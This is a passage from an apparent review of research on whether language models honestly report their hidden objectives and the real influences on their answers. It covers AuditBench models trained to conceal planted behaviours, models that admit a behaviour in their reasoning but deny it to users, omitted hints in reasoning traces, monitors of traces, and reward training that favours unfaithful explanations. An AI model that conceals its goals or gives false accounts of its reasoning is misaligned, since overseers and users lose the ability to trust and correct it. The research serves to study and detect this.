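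Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for *AuditBench*, because a single model gives little support for general conclusions. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly serving a country's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way.

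Many of these models confessed readily when asked. To make them harder to audit, Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, had another language model rewrite the replies without the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Half of the models learned only to imitate the rewritten replies. For the other half, the training also penalised the original confessions, which worked better.

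After this training, the models confessed far less often, even when asked new questions, but they all still showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. The training mainly changed what they said about this behaviour, so a truthfulness index would have fallen sharply between the two stages.

Models also confessed more readily when the objective was planted through documents rather than conversations, even after the training against confession. This is probably because the documents describe PRISM-4's behaviour explicitly, so a model can repeat the description without using any knowledge of itself. A confession is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge when the model learned only from example conversations.

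Sheshadri and colleagues also had an investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model at length and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate did not improve when the investigator could also drop the chat format and have the tested model continue raw text, but it rose to 58.0% when another language model wrote many different texts for the tested model to continue. The variety of prompts apparently mattered more than the change of format. Nearly all of this gain came from the models trained on documents, where the success rate exceeded 80%. The gain largely disappeared for models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing.

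### What a confession is worth

A confession is informative only if a model without the objective would not have made it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and the replica of Marks and colleagues' model 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and training. The ordinary model falsely answered yes to at least four, including whether it had a hidden objective and whether it had a goal it was not meant to disclose.

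The replica also answered yes to these two questions, but so did the model without the planted objective, so the replica's correct answers are uninformative. When asked whether it had a *secret* objective, the replica said no. It then falsely said that it had a secret objective to take over the world, and falsely denied having been trained to exploit reward models. An index would rate this model as honest if it relied on the word "hidden" and as dishonest if it relied on the word "secret".

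Cooney and colleagues also asked ordinary models about four AuditBench behaviours that none of the models had. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have them in 17.5–20% of its answers, and two newer Qwen models did so in 0–2.5%. This weakens both AuditBench and the replica, which use Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the false reports in that work may occur because this model describes itself poorly, rather than because of a general limit on self-report.

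A denial from a model trained to deny a behaviour is hard to interpret. The model may know about the behaviour and lie, but it may also have come to believe the denial, or have learned it as a fixed response to a certain kind of question. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models built for such experiments and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

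They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen, that acknowledge the hidden behaviour in the reasoning trace and deny it in the answer. One of them assumes that every user is a woman. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine form. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does, decides to deny this and answers that it has no information. The assumption also affected the model's behaviour in tasks unlike those in its training, so the model had learned more than a fixed response.

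Cooney and colleagues used these models to test lie detectors. Detectors based on the models' internal activity or on the probabilities of their answers had a median accuracy of 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The same detectors scored 0.81–0.85 on the untrained versions, which lied only because they were prompted to. A judge model that read the reasoning traces reached 0.82 on the trained liars, but this figure overstates the judge's accuracy because Cooney and colleagues had picked models whose traces revealed what they were hiding.

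### Training models to confess

If training can teach a model to conceal its objective, it might also teach a model to disclose it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each of which appeared once with a correct answer from the assistant and once with a wrong one. In both versions, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. GPT-4.1 thus learned to make mistakes and to admit them, but the examples never mentioned an objective.

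Li and colleagues tested the result on much longer tasks. They used the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, to give the model a second objective and tell it to keep that objective confidential. In one task the model had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. In another it booked only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more.

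When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained version nearly always admitted to one, and almost never confessed when it had none. Li and colleagues report that the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. They also divided each objective into three details, and the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, it did equally well when the prompt supplied an innocent objective that it could offer instead.

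This is a large effect, but the model could read the objective in its prompt. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to report an objective, but it does not show that the model can tell what drives its choices. Li and colleagues warn that the method may not work for objectives acquired in training. They also note that the model confessed to what the prompt had told it to do whether or not it had succeeded.

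The trained model may have confessed partly because it had become less likely to obey the system prompt, which contained an instruction that confessing would break. In a separate test where system and user instructions conflicted, the original model followed the system instruction 72% of the time and the trained model 61%. Li and colleagues think this weaker obedience contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause. That seems right, since an 11-point drop is small compared with the change from no confessions to nearly complete disclosure.

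When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as text, it revealed no details of its hidden objective in any task. The training apparently worked only when the model admitted mistakes it had made itself.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B through training. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter also worked on models that others had trained differently. With it attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time, even though they had been trained not to confess it.

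Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding a single fixed vector to the internal activity more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The full adapter also worked better in larger models, with correct reports rising from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Models of every size stayed below 10% without the adapter.

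The adapter also produces many false reports, often making models claim behaviours from its training set that they don't have. The standard AuditBench score doesn't reflect this problem, because the investigator gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. An auditor who doesn't already know the answer would need to know which guess to believe. The adapter scored 59% on this measure, barely above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues obtained with varied raw texts.

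*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found another weakness in an earlier version of this method. The adapter quickly memorised the models in its training set and did worse on models trained with other settings, such as a different learning rate. To address this, the researchers created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two models and merging their descriptions, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. The gain is useful but modest, and real developers' training will differ from the adapter's examples in many more ways than learning rate.

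### From planted objectives to ordinary ones

The preferences that Plunkett and colleagues planted were simple, linear and recent. Most objectives an auditor would care about probably have none of these properties, so it matters whether the results depend on them.

The planted preferences were simple. Each had five parts, and the question named all five, so the model only had to supply numbers and never had to notice by itself that something like commission was relevant. Reports seem to get worse when the objective has more structure. Shenoy and colleagues put 100 general questions to the replica of Marks and colleagues' model, which has 52 known behaviours that all serve its hidden aim of scoring well with reward models. The replica admitted to 2 of these behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. It never stated the aim itself, although someone who read all 16 admissions might work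 it out.

A linear objective helps the researcher as well as the model. Logistic regression recovers the weights of an agent that adds up attributes, but it would misdescribe an agent that compares suppliers on price and considers other attributes only when prices are equal. If such an agent explained its rule accurately, a researcher who compared the explanation with the fitted weights could judge it partly false. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting several rules to each person's choices and using the one that fit best.

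Shenoy and colleagues found direct evidence that recency matters by varying when two AuditBench behaviours entered the model. When the behaviours were added after the adapter's training, the model reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When they had been part of the base model throughout the adapter's training, the figures were 8% and 10%. One likely reason is that the adapter learns to describe what distinguishes one copy of the model from another, and a behaviour shared by every copy doesn't stand out. Values a model acquired early in its development would also be shared by every copy, so they wouldn't stand out either.

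*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied behaviour that no experimenter had planted. Blandfort and Pawar used nine public evaluations and models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One evaluation measures, for each subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with its actual rates.

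The correlation averaged 0.04 when the model saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. But asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging what *other* models predicted about themselves gave 0.35, so the models were describing AI assistants as a class. The word "you" did lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points compared with the question about agents in general.

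The models found nearly the same subjects hard, so they had almost nothing individual to report, and a null result there means little. In tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies, however, almost all of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and self-reports still correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08.

These findings are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose question placed the model in the middle of one decision. The rate at which a model gives in to pressure describes its behaviour across many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation in the model represents that rate. A model may be able to report what it is weighing now but not how often it gives in. Users who ask an agent about its goals usually want to know how it tends to behave across many conversations.

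Training on accurate reports also helped less here. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models learned to predict the kind of rate they had practised predicting. The same training changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations. In Plunkett and colleagues' work, the improvement did carry over from one set of purchases to another, but the question kept the same form.

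### Reports that nobody can check

Training a model on accurate reports requires knowing which reports are accurate. This is easy with planted objectives, but with ordinary ones the evaluator will sometimes have to guess. Friedl and colleagues show why this is a problem even when every answer the evaluator gives in training is right.

In one example, an agent learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its predictions. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, the agent may have learned to say whether the code is correct, or it may have learned to say what the engineer would think. Agents of both kinds would earn full marks in training and differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The first kind would report the flaw, while the second would call the code correct.

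Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator and prove two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. An honest agent would lose marks wherever the evaluator is wrong.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the training may produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any method that is indifferent between agents that perform equally well.

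The proof of the second result relies on the same ambiguity as the choice between Alder and Birch. If two goals earn the same marks in every training situation, we cannot use the marks to tell them apart.

Suppose the firm rewards the purchasing agent for describing its weights accurately, and checks each description by running a regression on the agent's choices. While quality and commission vary separately, the regression gives the right answer, so an honest agent and an evaluation simulator give the same description. If the agent then starts buying in a market where better suppliers always pay more commission, the regression can no longer separate the two, and the firm assumes that the agent is choosing for quality. An honest agent that still reports choosing for commission then gets a lower mark than a simulator that reports choosing for quality.

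In several of these experiments, training on accurate reports carried over to new cases. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, which shows only that scores alone cannot guarantee honesty. Real training methods may favour honest agents for other reasons. But the results also don't refute the worry behind the theorem, that a model may learn to say what researchers will accept. The researchers could check the answer in all of these experiments, so such a model could have scored just as well.

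One experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to showing whether training taught the model a habit of saying what it believed or a habit of giving the right answer. They chose very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, so that its belief differed from the truth. In one version of the training, the model called its usual answer false, which was correct but not what it believed, and its later confessions about hidden objectives mostly disappeared. In the other version, it called its usual answer true, and much of the effect returned. The habit that carried over therefore seems to have been saying what it believed. This is encouraging, though it comes from one model with objectives written in its prompt.

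The result also suggests that an evaluator can do harm by using information the model lacks. Plunkett and colleagues used the planted weights as correct answers, although the models had learned slightly different ones. They chose the planted weights so that the models could not succeed merely by reporting their leftover common-sense preferences. But wherever the two sets of weights differed, the training rewarded inaccurate self-descriptions. A more direct test of what such training teaches would be to plant one objective, show the evaluator only choices that point to another, and check which one the model reports.

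## Experiments that change one factor and check whether the explanation names it

Planting an objective requires training the model, which most people who rely on an AI agent can't do, but they can usually change what the agent reads. Suppose the firm runs the same purchase twice, first with Alder's commission at 0.9 and then at 0.3. If the agent picks Alder the first time and Birch the second, the commission changed its choice, and the firm can check whether the explanation mentions it.

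### Influence and mention

The experiment has three steps:

1. Record the model's decision on the original input.
2. Add or alter one factor, leave everything else alone, and record the new decision and the explanation for it.
3. Count the factor as influential if the decision changed, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives the example of asking a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. The experimenter then adds that Jordan did this "secretly", and the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Only that word was added, so it caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

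Every case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the factor changed the decision and whether the explanation names it. In this invented example, the firm alters the commission in 200 purchases by each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changed, explanation names commission | 40 | 40 |
| Choice changed, explanation omits commission | 10 | 10 |
| Choice unchanged, explanation names commission | 120 | 15 |
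| Choice unchanged, explanation omits commission | 30 | 135 |

Most studies report the acknowledgement rate, which is the share of influenced cases in which the explanation names the factor. It is 40 out of 50, or 80%, for both agents. But Agent A also names commission in 80% of the cases where the choice stayed the same, so a mention of commission in its explanation is no evidence that commission changed the choice.

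A correlation between influence and mention uses all four cells. If a, b, c and d are the four counts in a column, from top to bottom, the correlation is:

(a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

This gives 0 for Agent A and 0.68 for Agent B. An agent that always names the factor, or never names it, can't score well on this measure.

The acknowledgement rate also misses reasons that an agent claims but doesn't use. The purchasing agent from the earlier sections says it cares about quality, but quality has no weight in its choices. Changing a supplier's quality therefore doesn't change the choice, so no case enters the calculation and the rate would be zero divided by zero.

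A factor can carry weight in a decision even when changing it leaves the choice the same. If the firm raises Alder's commission from 0.9 to 1, the agent becomes more likely to pick Alder, but it would probably have picked Alder anyway. An explanation that names commission would then fall in the third row of the table even though it is true. Noah Siegel and colleagues, who developed the correlation, reduced this problem by measuring how far a change shifts the decision, not only whether the decision flips.

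### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this design to reasoning traces in 2023. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct option always had the same letter, then asked a new question. The models often picked that letter even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

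In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to the questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of options, but it changed too few answers to analyse. With the other five, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the tested model had acknowledged in its trace that it relied on the hint.

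| What the hint told the model | Influenced cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question listed this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

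Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters accounted for only 7% of the variation across all 12 models, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Models were most likely to acknowledge hints that suggested cheating and least likely to acknowledge social pressure. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps models mention unusual influences, such as a stolen answer key, more readily than ordinary ones, such as a professor's opinion. If so, traces are least informative about the influences that readers are least likely to suspect.

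DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice the figure that Yanda Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without the exact hints and the judge's instructions.

Some cases that count as influenced may also be accidents. A model that is unsure of its answer might change it when any text is added, and with four options it will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) guards against this by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and hinting at a wrong answer. Without a list of options, a model is much less likely to arrive at the same wrong answer by accident.

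### Named in the trace but not in the answer

Many users see only the final answer and not the reasoning trace behind it. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Among 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, the words appeared:

- in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%;
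- only in the trace in 55.4%;
- only in the answer in 0.5%;
- in neither in 11.8%.

The share of cases with a mention only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used the words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

These figures probably overstate how often a model recognised an influence and then left it out of its answer. The search terms included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which occur in ordinary reasoning, and a trace thousands of words long is much more likely to contain one than a short answer is. A model asked to select one option may also omit the hint because it omits nearly everything. Young suggests that the pattern is a by-product of training that rewards only the final answer, rather than intentional deception. Whatever the cause, the answer alone gives a reader much less information, so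 a firm that wants to know about its purchasing agent's commissions should ask for the trace.

A trace can include the words "a professor thinks the answer is C" without showing that the model relied on the professor. In the keyword search, models mentioned the professor's hint most openly, naming it in both texts in 58.8% of cases. But the judge in *Lie to Me*, which looked for reliance, found that models acknowledged the hint in only 53.9% of traces.

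In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics or other leanings. When a model's answer took the user's side, they counted how often the model had written in its trace that it would tailor the answer to the user.

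Gema and colleagues varied where the evidence of the user's views appeared and what form it took. Each model read it both in the user's message and, in separate runs, in the result of a tool call, such as a lookup of the user's emails. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or the raw emails, notes or browsing history. All 15 models stated the decision to tailor their answers less often when the evidence came from a tool, although the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate was also lower for raw material than for summaries, even though the models checked could identify the user's side from either in more than 80% of cases.

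Instructions didn't reliably close the gap between messages and tools. A prompt telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven of the 15 models, but in Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because the model became less open about tailoring its response to the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

This experiment's test of influence is weaker than Young's. Gema and colleagues included a case if the model had taken no firm position without the evidence and took one with it. Since each issue had two sides, some answers could have matched the user's view by coincidence, and a trace that didn't mention tailoring would then have been accurate. Coincidence is less likely to explain the gap between messages and tools, because the evidence was the same in both. The result matters especially for agents, which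 get most of their information from tools.

### What an omitted hint implies

Researchers often treat reasoning traces as descriptions of how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces, and 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on that assumption. The team concludes from the hint experiments and similar evidence that a trace alone isn't enough to explain a decision, though they would keep using traces for communication and monitoring.

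Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace is a summary, so one that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it influenced the answer. They then drew many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. For hints in data tags or in black squares marking the correct option, extra traces made almost no difference.

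The 90% figure could be this high even if most traces didn't mention the professor. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, about 89% of groups of 16 would include at least one mention, but an auditor who read a single trace would miss the hint 87% of the time. The 90% figure does show that the model can mention the professor, which is useful to know before training it to do so.

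They also argue that traces that don't mention the hint still help to produce the answer. When they replaced such a trace with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and the highest rate was 60%. They found, too, that part of a hint's effect on the answer can pass through a trace that never mentions it. These results show that traces are not always an afterthought, but not that they are accurate. A hint could lead a model to write a one-sided argument for C, which could then lead it to answer C, and someone reading the argument would still not know about the hint.

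Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, also alter the trace instead of the question, deleting one sentence at a time to see whether the answer changes. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, while GPT-5.4, when judging the tone of reviews, did so only 0.1% of the time. A low figure can mean that the sentences repeat one another. Kimi-K2.5 got almost no maths questions right without writing out its reasoning and 96% right with it, yet deleting any one sentence changed its answer only 1% of the time. The test measures how much an answer depends on the trace, whereas a truthfulness index must measure whether the trace gives the right reason. These can differ, since models whose answers depended most on their traces were also more likely to give in to a user's opinion.

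METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, replied to the hint experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It accepted that readers can't take everything in a trace at face value, and asked whether a trace contains enough information to monitor a model for bad behaviour in practice.

The hints in Anthropic's experiments were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required a calculation or solving a puzzle to get the answer. It paired them with maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so guessing was impractical.

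In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard for the model to use without reasoning in the trace, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. This is a looser standard than acknowledgement. A trace in which the model claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass if the model then did the clue's arithmetic. The models often failed the acknowledgement standard, even on hard clues.

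METR also gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and trace, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. It did about as well with the simple clues that traces often failed to acknowledge.

This is good evidence that a reader can infer more from a trace than it states, especially when the behaviour takes some planning. There are two reasons for caution. First, even a good detector raises many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, a detector with these rates would flag about 475 runs in every 10,000, and only 99 of those would have used one. Second, a correct answer to an impossible problem looks suspicious when the trace contains no solution. The purchasing agent's choice of Alder wouldn't look suspicious, because Alder does have the better quality, and a sound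 argument for it leaves no gap in the reasoning for a detector to find.

### Testing the reason the model gives

In all of these experiments, the researcher chooses the factor. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose starting instead from the factor that the model called decisive. The researcher would build a new version of the question around that factor and check whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies.

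To test the purchasing agent's claim that it chose Alder for its quality, the firm would make the two suppliers' quality equal, as in the earlier test that guaranteed high quality from both. The agent would still choose Alder over the cheaper Birch because of the commission. This would show that its claim about quality was false, which the acknowledgement rate could not detect.

Pres and colleagues define a score for this test but report no results from it. Applying it would require some difficult judgements. If an agent gives two reasons and either would be enough, removing one shouldn't change the choice. The explanation must be specific enough to imply a prediction, which "Alder is the best overall fit" is not. A model that contradicts its explanation once may be choosing partly at random, so each new case needs several runs.

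The same idea can be used to train models. Basu and Chakraborty describe work by Hase and Potts that rewards a model for traces that let a second model predict what the first will do when the question changes. A convincing explanation earns this reward only if it also leads to correct predictions.

### Explanations written for a reward

Most models learn to write their explanations under a different kind of reward. A reward model scores the whole reply but has no access to what caused the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows how this can favour false explanations.

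In one experiment, researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model an algebra problem together with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to look at the solutions. In another, the model had to choose "his" or "her" in a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the profession. To check whether the model followed these instructions, they removed the solution or replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person". The model did better at algebra when the solution was available and chose stereotypical pronouns more often when the sentence named the profession, so it was using both the solution and the profession.

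The reward model gave high scores to correct algebra answers, but lower ones if the explanation acknowledged using the book. Ferreira and colleagues first used it to pick the best of 16 replies. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The model's advantage over a model without the solution shrank slightly, so these results don't show that it copied more. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence, because the extra stereotyping due to the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points while acknowledgement rose by only 7 points.

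They then trained the model to prefer the replies that the reward model ranked highest. They called an explanation unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when it had the forbidden information, and the explanation didn't acknowledge using it. On the pronoun task, training with the larger of two reward models raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. With the smaller one, the share stayed about the same, at 13.2%. On the algebra task, the increases were small with both.

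To reduce this, they told the reward model when a reply had relied on the forbidden information. If removing that information changed a correct or stereotypical answer, they added a sentence to the reply admitting its use. With the larger reward model, unfaithful explanations fell from 20.8% to 12.3% on the pronoun task and from 27.2% to 23.6% on the algebra task. Some of this improvement probably came from the model using the forbidden information less, rather than explaining itself better, because the added sentence lowered the score of any reply that depended on that information.

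Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't solve the problem either. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Han and colleagues in which this training reduced faithfulness by 10–14 points without reducing accuracy. In the study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, models that learned to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

A more direct approach is to reward the model for mentioning a factor if and only if the factor changed its decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* did this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The factor had changed the decision in half of the training cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only half of the available reward. When the factor was a random inserted word, the correlation between the word's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation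 rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

The researchers also trained copies of the models just to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. These answers correlated with the truth at 0.54 and 0.55. Yet when the same copies explained a decision in their own words, they often wrote that the word had no effect, which suggests that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it.

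The gains carried over well to questions from other datasets but not to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 when the factor was a user's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Training on opinions didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

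Two details make the gains less certain. Before training, the researchers labelled which factors influenced the models' decisions, and they didn't update these labels as the models changed. A higher score may therefore partly mean that the models' decisions had moved towards the old labels. For opinions, the paper also gives identical scores for the two kinds of training, 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen, which may be a copying error. The results for random words are more reliable.

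### One factor at a time

Even a perfect score in these experiments covers only the factor that the researcher chose to change. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly objects that each test is tied to a particular task or shortcut and must be redesigned for each setting. Results for one factor can also reveal little about another. In Young's results, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint about the grader 96.4% of the time but the professor's hint only 24.2% of the time. If the firm tests price, quality and commission, it will learn nothing about whether the agent prefers suppliers with a particular owner.

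Changing one factor at a time can also miss influences when either one is enough to produce the same choice. Suppose one supplier offers both a much lower price and a much higher commission than its rival, and the purchasing agent would still prefer that supplier if the firm removed either advantage alone. The test would then count neither as influential, although together they determine the choice. If the agent's explanation accurately named both, the test would wrongly treat both claims as false.

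The results also don't show how much a factor matters. Larger changes flip the choice more often, so cutting Alder's commission by 0.6 will alter many more decisions than cutting it by 0.1. An agent could mention commission every time commission changed its decision and still describe it as minor compared with price. To check that description, the firm would have to vary all the attributes by different amounts and in different combinations, then estimate the weight of each from the agent's choices.

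## Surveys that compare declared values with choices

Agents also make general claims about what they value, and a single decision can't show whether they are true. The purchasing agent might say that it puts fairness to suppliers ahead of saving money. To check this, the firm could give it many purchasing decisions in which the fairer option costs more and count how often it chooses that option.

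Economists call the preferences that people report their stated preferences, and the ones that their choices imply their revealed preferences. The two often differ, partly because people report ideals or whatever sounds respectable, while real choices involve trade-offs. Researchers have carried the distinction over to language models, usually in three steps:

1. Ask the model in general terms which of two principles matters more.
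2. Describe concrete cases in which the principles conflict, and ask the model to choose.
3. Compare the ranking from the general questions with the ranking from the cases.

They ask the questions in separate conversations, since a model that can see its earlier answers may choose so as to match them.

### Comparing two rankings

The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n values and no ties, and d is the difference between a value's two ranks, the correlation is:

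1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here is an invented result for the purchasing agent:

| Value | Stated rank | Rank in choices | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness to suppliers | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Low cost | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Speed | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. Identical rankings would give 1 and reversed ones −1.

With four values, a score of 0.4 is weak evidence, because 9 of the 24 possible orders would score at least that much. With 16 values, a random order would score 0.4 or more only about 6% of the time. Ranks also ignore how strongly the agent prefers one value to another. Low cost ranks above fairness whether the agent prefers it in 51% of cases or in 99%. If an agent is nearly indifferent between its values, small chance variations in its choices can therefore lower its score a lot.

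### General principles and concrete cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared principles two at a time instead of ranking a whole list. They wrote 23 general questions on topics such as moral dilemmas, financial risk and fairness, each with several concrete cases. They asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often each model endorsed a principle, then measured how often its choices in the concrete cases followed that principle. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

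They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. It averaged 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini, and they conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more. That doesn't follow, because the divergence uses the same answer counts as the simple difference but gives more weight to shifts away from a one-sided starting point. A fall from 99% to 59% scores 1.22, while a rise from 50% to 90% scores 0.37, although both are changes of 40 percentage points. GPT's divergence may be higher because its general answers were more one-sided.

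Some of the deviations are also doubtful. GPT-4.1 said that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five. When swerving would hit two people, it chose not to swerve. Gu and colleagues count this as abandoning the principle of producing the best total outcome, but GPT-4.1 had only endorsed sacrificing one person. Another general question was whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. The answer isn't a claim about the model's own preferences, so its choices can't show that it misdescribed them.

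In the two cases about partners, GPT played characters who had the same looks and income but differed in gender. It picked the better-looking partner when playing a man called Peter and the higher earner when playing a woman called Kate. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, ran a much larger survey. They combined 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as equality, loyalty and social power, with 12 countries and 11 topics. For each of the 7,392 combinations, they generated one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. Seven models then rated their agreement with the value and, separately, chose between the two actions.

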